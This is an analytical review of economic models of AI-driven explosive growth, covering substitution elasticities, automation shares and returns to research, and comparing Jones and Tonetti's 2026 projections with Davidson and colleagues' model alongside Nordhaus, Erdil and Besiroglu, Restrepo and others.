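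With complementary research tasks, a single round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, unless φ is 1. If machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining research tasks each year and the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows at

$$\frac{m}{(1-\sigma)(1-\phi)}$$

With m at 1% and both σ and φ at 0.5, the formula gives 4% a year. It holds only if the capital available for research grows faster than m/(1 − σ), which in this model requires φ to be above zero. At the φ of −2 that Davidson took from Bloom and colleagues, capital for research would grow too slowly and growth would fade. Steady automation of research therefore doesn't sustain growth in this model unless the returns to research are high enough.

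Full automation might not be enough for explosive growth either because, as Benjamin Jones later told Davidson, even a superintelligent system might be unable to improve some essential physical process. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have become modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits.

Aghion and colleagues add that AI might learn more existing knowledge than any person can, which would remove one reason why ideas get harder to find. If ideas also get harder to find because fewer remain, better researchers won't make them more plentiful. Fast innovation might also weaken the incentive to innovate, because each invention would earn profits for less time before another replaced it. Aghion and colleagues give no dates or probabilities for these possibilities.

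### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration in US data. He concluded that a singularity is not near, both in his working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), and in the journal version (2021).

On the production side, Nordhaus uses the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and all other inputs. This elasticity is not σ, and he does not model f. If his elasticity is above 1, information capital comes to dominate the economy and growth accelerates, but if it is below 1, faster computers eventually stop mattering. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive.

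He also tests substitution between consumer goods, using up to 90 categories of spending. If goods are complements, people spend a larger share of their budget on whatever becomes relatively more expensive. He regresses the change in spending on the change in relative price. The coefficient equals one minus the elasticity of substitution if consumers buy proportionally more of everything as they get richer.

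For 1929 to 2012, the coefficient is 0.44, which implies an elasticity of 0.56. Pooling shorter periods gives 0.81. For 1990 to 2013, the estimate is 1.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1. These elasticities are between finished goods, each of which combines many tasks, so they are only loosely related to σ.

His six tests on the production side look for consequences of easy substitution.

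| Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | No |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods getting cheaper faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | No |
| Capital growing faster than output | Slightly slower than output | No |
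| Rising share of information capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Faster wage growth | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | No |

In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Linear extrapolation of the recent trend puts that at around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the trend in information capital gives an even later date. These extrapolations are a poor guide because the process speeds up in his own model. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that a transformation driven by self-improving AI could come with very little warning in economic statistics. The absence of signs in the data therefore cannot rule it out.

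The two positive results are also hard to interpret. In the formula from Aghion and colleagues, an increase in f raises capital's share even if σ stays below 1, so a rising capital share might reflect more automation without any change in how easily tasks substitute for each other.

Since the Trammell and Korinek review, one co-author has extended the analysis to 2025 and found that the conclusions still hold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* gives a more detailed update, following 12 indicators. As of July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. It rated six indicators neutral, including the growth of output and productivity, and four as mild evidence. The two it rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock.

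"Strong" means unusually high compared with a trend that the lab holds flat after 2010. An indicator can therefore qualify by continuing to rise as it did before modern AI, and the lab describes both of these indicators as continuing historical trends. The lab also dropped the 2021 article's direct test of substitution between capital and labour, because timely and consistent estimates are difficult to maintain. The update therefore provides evidence about growth but not about whether the elasticity of substitution has changed.

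### Automating goods, research or both

Trammell and Korinek organise the literature by what machines automate. They use "automation" to mean that capital substitutes for labour well enough to sustain growth by itself, which requires an economy-wide elasticity above 1. In a task model with σ below 1, this happens when f reaches 1, or earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. The table restates their main cases, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery.

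| What machines automate | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Goods only | No scarce natural resource | Accelerates as technology improves |
| Goods only | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Settles at a higher rate |
| Research only | φ below 0 | Settles at a somewhat higher rate, if population grows |
| Research only | φ above 0 | Output becomes infinite in finite time |
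| Research only | Research cannot be done faster by adding researchers | Bounded, though it may rise |
| Both | Most cases | Output becomes infinite in finite time |

Automating goods production leads to fast growth more reliably than automating only research, which has a wider range of outcomes. At φ = −2, automating only research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half. If population grows at 1% a year, technology would grow at 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

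Automating research alone could have a much larger effect in the short run than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of invention might then produce the machines that automate everything else, in which case the modest long-run result for automating research alone would never apply.

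They also give reasons why φ = −2 could be too pessimistic. Average researcher ability may have fallen as the profession grew, whereas an AI developer can copy its best system. One estimate that allows for this decline implies a φ of about −0.7, which is still below zero, so correcting for ability would not by itself make research automation explosive.

### When Cobb-Douglas matters

In parts of their review, Trammell and Korinek set an elasticity of substitution to exactly 1, mostly to make the mathematics easier. They do this for natural resources, as a compromise between a hard limit on output and no limit at all. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising.

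They acknowledge that resources may become a tighter bottleneck in the long run, but expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first. By their formula, with φ at −2 and research fully automated, growth would keep accelerating until the resource share passed one-third, so the Cobb-Douglas assumption affects how the boom ends more than whether it begins.

In some models, the result depends completely on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still need workers. If the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly 1, consumption grows quickly while labour keeps a constant share of income. With a capital share of one-third in that sector, machines multiplying at 30% a year would raise consumption by about 10% a year. If the elasticity is even slightly below 1, labour eventually holds consumption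 back, and if it is slightly above 1, labour's share goes to zero. Trammell and Korinek call the case where the elasticity is exactly 1 an edge case and set it aside.

The condition for a singularity under partial automation, which Davidson also uses, as do Korinek and Suh, depends just as much on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. A threshold such as automating 75% of tasks is therefore much weaker evidence than the results for full automation.

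### Putting odds on explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who later worked on GATE, go further in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and assign probabilities. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI that can do most or all human work arrives in time, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They count growth as explosive if world output in a single year exceeds its previous peak by 30%, whereas Davidson's probabilities required more than ten years of such growth.

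Their strongest argument is that more output supports more research, which raises output further. If machines can do all the work, growth accelerates as long as the inputs that an economy can accumulate have returns to scale of at least 0.68, meaning that doubling them raises output by at least 60%. Fixed inputs such as land could account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration, even with Bloom and colleagues' low estimate of the returns to research.

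Their next argument does not depend on technical progress. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per digital worker. At that price, an economy could grow 30% a year by saving a fifth of its output and investing it in digital workers and other capital.

The 20% figure is optimistic because it excludes depreciation and the cost of robots. Yet the cost estimate assumes that chips last three years, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rapid depreciation could double the required saving rate to 40%. They also note that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one, their formula would require a saving rate of 83% even before depreciation, or 56% if half of them did. Cheaper chips would lower these rates but would not reduce the cost of the robots.

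Their case for partial automation uses the output ceiling. They take values of σ from 0.45 to 0.87, which another research team found for capital and labour in the US economy. These values may be too high for σ between tasks, for the reason Jones and Tonetti give. But even the lowest value allows more than a decade of explosive growth once machines do 90% of tasks, if workers can change tasks freely.

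Erdil and Besiroglu then try a pessimistic case, in which people insist on human workers for a quarter of all tasks and σ is one-third. Output can still rise eightfold if displaced workers change jobs, but it only doubles if they can't. They say the eightfold rise would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade, though average growth reaches 30% a year only if it takes less than eight years. Elsewhere in the review, they say the same two values could plausibly prevent explosive growth if AI proves too unreliable to work unsupervised. Both claims can hold, because an eightfold rise is explosive only if it happens fast enough.

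Slow automation is one of the objections they find more compelling. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, average growth would be only 12% a year. But they doubt the transition could take that long. Even if full automation needed ten billion times more training compute than the first AI to affect the economy, they expect investment and better technology to close the gap within 30 to 40 years. They add that the tasks automated last are worth the most, so growth would be concentrated near the end of the transition.

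Erdil and Besiroglu give each of five objections a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics. They give four others 1–10% each, including physical limits and a preference for human workers. If the nine were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would imply about a 24% chance that none blocks explosive growth.

Their estimate of roughly even odds therefore depends on the objections tending to hold or fail together. They argue that the objections do, partly because several work only if σ is low, and partly because very capable AI might find ways around many bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but they don't estimate how closely the objections are related. A reader who thought the objections were mostly independent could accept every individual judgement and still consider explosive growth unlikely.

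### When computing power sets the pace

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work at a finite cost and that computing power will grow without limit. He then asks which work people would still do.

He divides work into bottlenecks and supplementary work. Bottlenecks, such as producing energy, must expand as the economy grows or else become extremely valuable. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which he suggests may include crafts and hospitality. He proves that computers eventually do all bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

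The proof holds for any finite elasticity of substitution, σ. In the constant-elasticity formula, the value of one more unit of a task is proportional to (Y/X)^(1/σ), where Y is output and X is the amount of the task. If Y keeps growing and X doesn't, that value rises without limit. Every task is then a bottleneck in his sense, and replacing people eventually becomes worthwhile however much computing it takes, with σ affecting only when this happens.

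After that, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo doesn't forecast growth, but a forecast can be derived from his figures for world computing capacity. Capacity rose from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, or 29% a year, and has since risen to about 10²¹, or roughly 47% a year. If computing kept growing at the more recent rate, output growth would be well above the explosive threshold.

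However, computing has grown this fast partly because it was a small part of the economy, so spending on it could rise much faster than output. Once computers do most of the work, further growth has to come from saving and from cheaper or better machines, as in the other models. Restrepo also counts the energy needed for physical work as part of computing power, and energy use has never grown nearly that fast.

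He takes the growth of computing power as given, so higher output does not pay for more computers. This also explains why he finds no singularity when AI does research, since technology then improves at a rate set by the growth of computing power. Trammell and Korinek include the feedback from output to computing power, which makes output infinite in most of their cases with full automation.

### Where the reviews part

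The reviews mostly agree about what full automation would do, but they differ on whether it will happen and how long partial automation might last.

| Review | Elasticity | Will f reach 1? | How long partial automation lasts | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | σ below 1, with σ = 1 as a special case | Unsettled | Possibly forever | Conditions only |
| Nordhaus | Tested through its effects | Not modelled | Not modelled | A century or so away on current trends |
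| Trammell and Korinek | Capital–labour elasticity, above or below 1 | Likely eventually | No estimate | Conditions only |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.45 to 0.87 | Assumed, or nearly so, in the main case | 30 to 40 years at most | 33–66%, given sufficient AI this century |
| Restrepo | Any finite value | Yes, for bottleneck work | No estimate | Only if computing power grows fast enough |

Trammell and Korinek expect rising wages to lead eventually to full automation. If machines that do all human work can be built at some cost, however high, and wages keep rising, the machines will one day be cheaper than people. This argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough that suddenly makes machines cheap, but it doesn't establish whether full automation is ten years away or two hundred.

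It also assumes that a machine can provide what the customer wants. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never tired. That is plausible when people care about the result of the service, but less convincing for a chess tournament. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that spectators want to watch people play even though computers play better. They guess that 5–10% of current tasks are like this. If so, f would stop at 90–95%, and growth would eventually run into a very high ceiling.

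How long partial automation lasts matters even if everyone agrees on σ. If σ is 0.5 and workers can change tasks freely, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% raises the output ceiling 25-fold. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, this transition takes about 160 years and adds 2 percentage points to annual growth. If it takes 40 years, the slow end of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, growth averages about 8% a year. For growth to average 30%, the transition would have to take about 12 years, and capital would have to accumulate fast enough to keep up.

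## Why do two models from 2026 reach such different results?

The pace of partial automation also separates two growth models from 2026. Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues past patterns of automation, US output per person in 2040 will be only 3% higher than if growth had stayed constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek) reports a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and Korinek also wrote earlier work discussed above.

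Both teams model the same loop, in which machines help with research and research produces better machines. But Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, while the other team's main results use 1. The teams also differ on how fast the automated share (f) rises and on the returns to research (φ).

### Separating machines from workers in US data

Official statistics record output, hours worked, the capital stock, and how income divides between capital and labour, but not how good a machine is at a given task. Jones and Tonetti use a task model to infer from these figures how productive machines and workers are at individual tasks.

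In their model, a machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but the tasks themselves are complements. Machines and workers each have their own productivity at every task, and a third term covers any other progress that raises output across the board. (They write β for f, and x for m, the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year.)

The calculation starts from growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth not due to extra capital or labour. In US private business, this averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that labour became 2.3% more effective each year. Since labour earned 65% of income, that alone would have raised total factor productivity by 1.5% a year, more than the actual 1.2%. Capital must therefore have become about 1% less effective each year, even though machines were improving.

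Automation resolves the puzzle, because it spreads capital more thinly and, by the formula from Aghion and colleagues, makes labour more effective at the rate m/(1 − σ). With m at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, this comes to 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole improvement in labour. That leaves nothing for workers getting better at their tasks or for other progress. The growth has to come from machines:

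$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell), \qquad b \le g_A - \frac{m}{1-\sigma}$$

Here g_TFP is productivity growth, s_K is capital's share of income, and g_A is the growth in labour's effectiveness. Machine and worker productivity at the task level grow at rates g_k and g_ℓ, respectively. The baseline b combines g_ℓ with other progress. For private business, b is at most −0.1%, so machine productivity must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The gap is at least 3.2 points in each of the five individual sectors studied.

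These are lower bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If machines mostly took over tasks that needed few workers, the true gap could be smaller.

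### A chatbot's estimate of the automated share

No statistical agency measures f, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each was automated in each decade. The unweighted average for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

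These shares are not comparable with GATE's starting value of 10%, because Jones and Tonetti count only tasks that existed in 1950. Much of what they count as automated is therefore work that nobody today thinks of as a job for people. They treat newer work, such as typing data into a spreadsheet, as a new way of doing an old task.

The next table gives the lower bound on the gap between machine and worker productivity growth, in percentage points a year. The last column shows the bound if σ is still 0.3 but automation proceeded at half the estimated rate.

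| Sector | Estimated m | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 4.2% | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |

The finding that the gap is at least 3 points therefore depends more on the chatbot's estimates than on σ. If the automation rate is halved, the bound for private business falls to nearly zero. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get standard errors. This would show how consistent the chatbot's estimates are, but it wouldn't correct a bias that affects every run.

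When σ is higher, automation accounts for more of labour's improvement, which lowers the baseline and widens the gap. In an early draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti also tried σ = 0.75, and the baseline fell to −4.3% a year. That would mean that workers or the rest of the economy had been getting steadily and drastically worse for seven decades. As σ approaches 1, the baseline falls without limit. The value that Davidson and colleagues use is therefore incompatible with these accounts, unless the chatbot has greatly overestimated past automation.

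Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared, or 57% if σ is 0.1. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, because ever better machines would have made the same old tasks ever cheaper. (This assumes that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly without new tasks to use them on.)

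### From past automation to future growth

Before projecting growth, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by about 18% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5, and more than threefold with σ at 0.75.

The calculation assumes displaced workers stay idle. Labour earns about two-thirds of income, so cognitive workers are roughly half the workforce by pay. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, output would rise by about 48% with σ at 0.3 and would double with σ at 0.5. Reallocation more than doubles the gain at the paper's preferred elasticity, but the result is still far from explosive.

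In their full model, f is no longer an input. Ideas improve machines, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to

$$\dot Q = \bar q\,R\,Q^{\phi}, \qquad \phi = -2$$

where R is research spending, a fixed share of output, and q̄ is a constant. Since research uses the same final output as everything else, a single elasticity of 0.3 applies to both goods and ideas. Automating production automatically automates research to the same degree.

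Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of values. In the first, which they describe as a continuation of historical patterns, machine productivity starts out growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, as in private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer sector, and the gap between machine and worker productivity growth is 9.5 points. In both, worker productivity grows by 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement.

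The computer case is less extreme than it sounds. Productivity in the computer sector grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, but much of that was baseline growth, perhaps as high as 9% a year. The simulation uses only the gap between machines and workers, so output per person starts out growing at 4.2% a year.

With historical values, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Output per person is 3% above its trend in 2040 and 13% above in 2060. At a steady m of 1.7%, the automated share would reach about 86% in 2040 and 90% in 2060. The share rises slightly faster in the model because m gradually increases.

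In the computer case, growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% in 2040, when output per person is 2.4 times its trend level. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, so 2030, for example, is best read as ten years after machines throughout the economy began to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti run each case with three endings, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or approach full automation without reaching it. With historical values, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether machines do the last few tasks determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it has almost no effect on this century's output.

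### How close the projection is to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, Φ. It applies to the ending in which f approaches 1 but never reaches it:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right), \qquad s_K = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\sigma)}$$

The exponents θ_k and θ_ℓ measure how much a 1% increase in ideas improves machines and workers. The parameter μ describes how quickly machines lose their advantage as tasks get harder for them, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income. In effect, Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ exceeds 1, growth reinforces itself and becomes explosive.

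Φ is 0.95 with historical values and 2.06 in the computer case. (The paper lists μ as 3.46 and another parameter as 3.93, but the reported results require μ to be 3.93, so the two values have apparently changed places.)

A Φ of 0.95 is so close to the boundary of 1 that raising σ from 0.3 to 0.33, with nothing else changed, would push it over. Crossing the boundary would make little difference for a very long time, because an explosion with Φ barely above 1 takes thousands of years. Below the boundary, growth of output per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth. With population growing at 1% a year, that is 19% a year, though this long-run rate is of little use for predicting growth at any date readers might care about. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90, 32% if Φ were 0.97, and under 5% if Φ stayed at 0.95 but population grew at 0.25%, GATE's rate for the workforce.

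For a rough estimate, Jones and Tonetti also express Φ in terms of observable growth rates:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + m/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

Raising the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.5 has the same effect on Φ as raising the pace of automation m from 1.7% to 2.4% a year. The computer case raises m to about 4%, a much bigger change.

### What changed between drafts

The widely quoted figures of 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% in 2060 come from the January draft. The table compares that draft with the March 2026 version, the source of all the projections above.

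| | January | March, historical values | March, computer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (σ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machine–worker gap | 5.0 points | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Output per person in 2040, against trend | 4% higher | 3% higher | 140% higher |
| Output per person in 2060, against trend | 19% higher | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks stay human |

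In January, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5, which they justified as a common choice in work on tasks. In March they lowered it to 0.3, citing a survey of estimates for capital and labour. With Φ at 1.40, growth in the January draft eventually exploded even if machines never quite reached full automation. In the March version, it does so only if machines improve as fast as in the computer sector.

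The projections for 2040 and 2060 barely changed, though, because both drafts have to fit the same history. At the higher elasticity, automation alone would have produced more growth than actually occurred, so the January model offsets the excess by having other productivity fall by 1.5% a year. In the March model, it falls by only 0.6% a year.

The January draft tested a one-time 25% increase in research productivity, on top of automation's effect on research, and had no computer case. With this increase, output per person in 2040 was 22% above trend instead of 4%. In both versions, speeding up technology changes the next two decades far more than changing σ does.

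A newer version followed in May 2026. Its fastest scenario has growth rising to 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about that work and a talk by Charles Jones. The fastest scenario in the March version reached just under 10%. The blogger still finds this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows.

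### AI workers that improve AI workers

Jones and Tonetti use one stock of ideas for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. This lets AI software and computer chips each have their own returns to research.

The loop has a technological part and an economic part. AI systems that do research produce better algorithms and chips, which increase the number and quality of AI systems. AI systems also raise economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two parts together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

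*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives the resulting thresholds. Automating 8% of workers' tasks in every sector is enough to double the economy's balanced growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth explosive. Whether growth explodes depends only on labour's current share of income, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks automated in each sector.

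A threshold of 13% is startling next to the 75% capital share in Davidson's 2021 report. A simplified version with fewer sectors shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the number of human workers is constant and AI does a share f of workers' tasks everywhere. Let a be the growth rate of the AI workforce, measured by how much work it can do, and let y be output growth. Then

$$a = y + h + s, \qquad h = 5fa, \qquad s = fa, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{3}fa + 0.35y + 0.65fa$$

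In the first equation, AI capacity grows with spending on chips, which follows output, and with improvements in hardware (h) and software (s). The other equations describe how the AI workforce affects each technology and output. The 5 follows from the φ of 0.8 for computer hardware in Davidson's 2021 report, because a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1/(1 − φ) percent, or 5%. For general technology, φ is −2, so the same formula gives one-third. The value of 1 for software is an assumption.

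Solving the last equation gives y = 1.5fa, so a = 7.5fa. Growth can sustain itself without additional people once 7.5f reaches 1, at f = 13%. If hardware research had the same poor returns as general technology, the threshold would be about 35%, so the high returns to chip research account for the drop from there to 13%. The rest of the gap arises because the 75% includes the share of income that capital already earns, and because the 2021 condition has no separate progress in AI software and chips. The exact match with the published 13% is partly luck, since automating hardware research counts five times as much as automating goods production in this version, whereas Davidson and colleagues find a ratio of about ten.

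In the simplified version, growth responds unevenly to automation because each additional automated task strengthens a feedback loop that is already close to sustaining itself. If the human workforce grows slowly, output growth doubles when f reaches about 7% and is nine times its original rate at 12%.

For the six-year simulation, Davidson and colleagues use different shares: AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector. In the simplified version, automating the 5% provides about a third of the feedback needed for an explosion, and the rest has to come from software research's own improvements. These are enough if a 1% increase in software research effort eventually raises software efficiency by more than about 0.67%. Unlike the 13% threshold, this result depends heavily on the returns to software research.

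### What Cobb-Douglas leaves out

Those thresholds depend on an elasticity of exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, where output has no ceiling under partial automation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do, and they consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI.

When σ is below 1, extra AI workers become less valuable as their number grows. Davidson and colleagues, citing Jones and Tonetti, call this effect endogenous dampening. The next table shows how strong it is if AI does 13% of workers' tasks, the number of AI workers then rises tenfold, and people stay in their current tasks.

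| σ | AI's share of spending on work, starting from 13% | Rise in the labour side of production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 6% |

At 0.3, a tenfold increase produces almost all the gain that an infinite increase would. The loop in the previous section relies on AI keeping its 13% share of spending however cheap it becomes.

Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The income-share formula from Aghion and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the speed required. For AI to keep its share of income, the ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI workers per human worker.

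According to the team's summary, the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. If the same savings apply to running AI systems, the AI workforce grows about tenfold a year. With σ at 0.3, the automated share would then have to rise from 13% to 43% in the first year, 79% in the second and 95% in the third. With σ at 0.5, it would have to reach 32%, 59% and 82% in those years. At the historical pace in Jones and Tonetti's data, it would reach only 17% after three years.

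Slower growth in computing would relax the requirement, but it would also weaken the loop. When tasks are complementary, the result therefore depends on how fast the number of AI workers grows relative to the range of work they can do, rather than on the 13% threshold.

The team adds other cautions. Just above the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite. Physical limits on building computing power could also slow the process, and the authors describe their result as a statement about possibility. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

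### Exchanging the assumptions

The two models are easier to compare side by side.

| | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (σ) | 0.3 in goods and research | 1 in the main results |
| What f counts | Tasks that existed in 1950, 81% automated by 2023 | Tasks that workers do today, starting near zero |
| How f changes | Rises as machines get cheaper | Set directly, at 13% everywhere or at 100% in software research and 5% elsewhere |
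| Returns to research | φ = −2 for a single stock of ideas | Separate for each technology, much higher for hardware |
| Fastest result | Infinite income before 2060 | Infinite output within six years |

The automated shares in the table are closer than they look. On Jones and Tonetti's scale, machines already do 81% of all tasks, so automating 13% of the tasks that workers still do raises that share by only about 2.5 percentage points, to 83.5%. Historically, machines have taken over 13% of the remaining tasks roughly every eight years, so the US economy has gone through about nine such steps since 1950 without exploding. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Davidson and colleagues, because most of those machines did nothing to improve the machines that came after them. But it does show that the share of tasks automated is not enough on its own to predict an explosion.

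The gap in returns to research is also smaller than the values of φ suggest. Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 describes ideas in general, but each idea improves machines several times over. In their model, a 1% rise in research spending eventually makes machines 1.4% more productive with historical values and 3.3% more productive in the computer case. In the simplified loop above, the same rise improves hardware and software by a combined 6%. Replacing that 6% with Jones and Tonetti's figures would raise the explosive threshold from 13% to about 35% with historical values, or 21% in the computer case. AI could still reach either threshold without automating most work.

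Changing the elasticity, σ, has a much larger effect. Suppose software research is fully automated and AI software becomes unlimited, as in the six-year simulation, but σ is 0.3 and AI still performs only 5% of tasks elsewhere. The labour side of production outside software then rises by about 2% if displaced workers stay idle and 8% if they all find other tasks. The software explosion still happens, because no human bottleneck remains in that sector, but it barely affects the rest of the economy.

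The assumption that AI stays at 5% is hard to believe if software improves without limit, because such software would presumably learn to do much more than 5% of other work. The outcome would then depend on how quickly it takes over those tasks, and neither the 5% assumption nor Jones and Tonetti's historical average gives that speed.

Neither team has published a headline projection with the other's elasticity (σ). Jones and Tonetti vary σ in their account of the past and in their one-off calculations for software and cognitive work, but each draft's growth projections use a single value. Their model also requires σ to be below 1. With their March values, capital's long-run share of income reaches 100% at a σ of about 0.75, so the formula for Φ breaks down well before the Cobb-Douglas case of σ = 1. Davidson and colleagues analyse bottlenecks, but their published summaries give no threshold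 or date for σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti have the better evidence on the elasticity itself. If the elasticity were 1 and all tasks were equally important, machines that did 81% of tasks would earn 81% of income, but capital earned 42% in 2023. With an elasticity of 1, computers' share of US business income should also have risen as they spread to more work, but it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

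Their argument for slow growth over the next few decades is weaker, because it assumes AI will automate work about as fast as earlier machines did. Their own computer case keeps σ at 0.3 and still raises output per person in 2040 from 3% to 140% above trend.

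## Which assumption drives each model's headline growth rate?

A single assumption can account for most of a model's headline growth rate, but that assumption differs between models. In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to 0.3 removes most of the explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, keeping σ at 0.3 but letting machines improve faster turns a slow projection into a fast one. The table compares the models.

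| Model | σ | Automated share (f), start to end | When machines can do every task | Does AI do research? | Headline growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 report | Below 1, no value given | No path given | Once AI matches any remote worker, 45% likely by 2080 | Yes | Above 30% a year this century, about 30% likely |
| Davidson, 2023 model | Below 1 | Under 1% to 100% | Once training compute reaches a set level | Yes | Peak of 85% a year |
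| GATE | 0.61 | 10% to 100% | Once the largest training run reaches $10^{34}$ effective FLOP | No general research | 6% to 60% a year |
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | 61% to 100% | After 20 or 5 years | Only in an extension | 18% a year in the long run |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical values | 0.3 | 81% in 2023, approaching 100% | Never quite, in the baseline | Yes | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer case | 0.3 | As above | As above | Yes | Nearly 10% a year in 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
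| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0% to 100% in software research and 5% elsewhere | Not required | Yes | Infinite output within six years |

The starting shares measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

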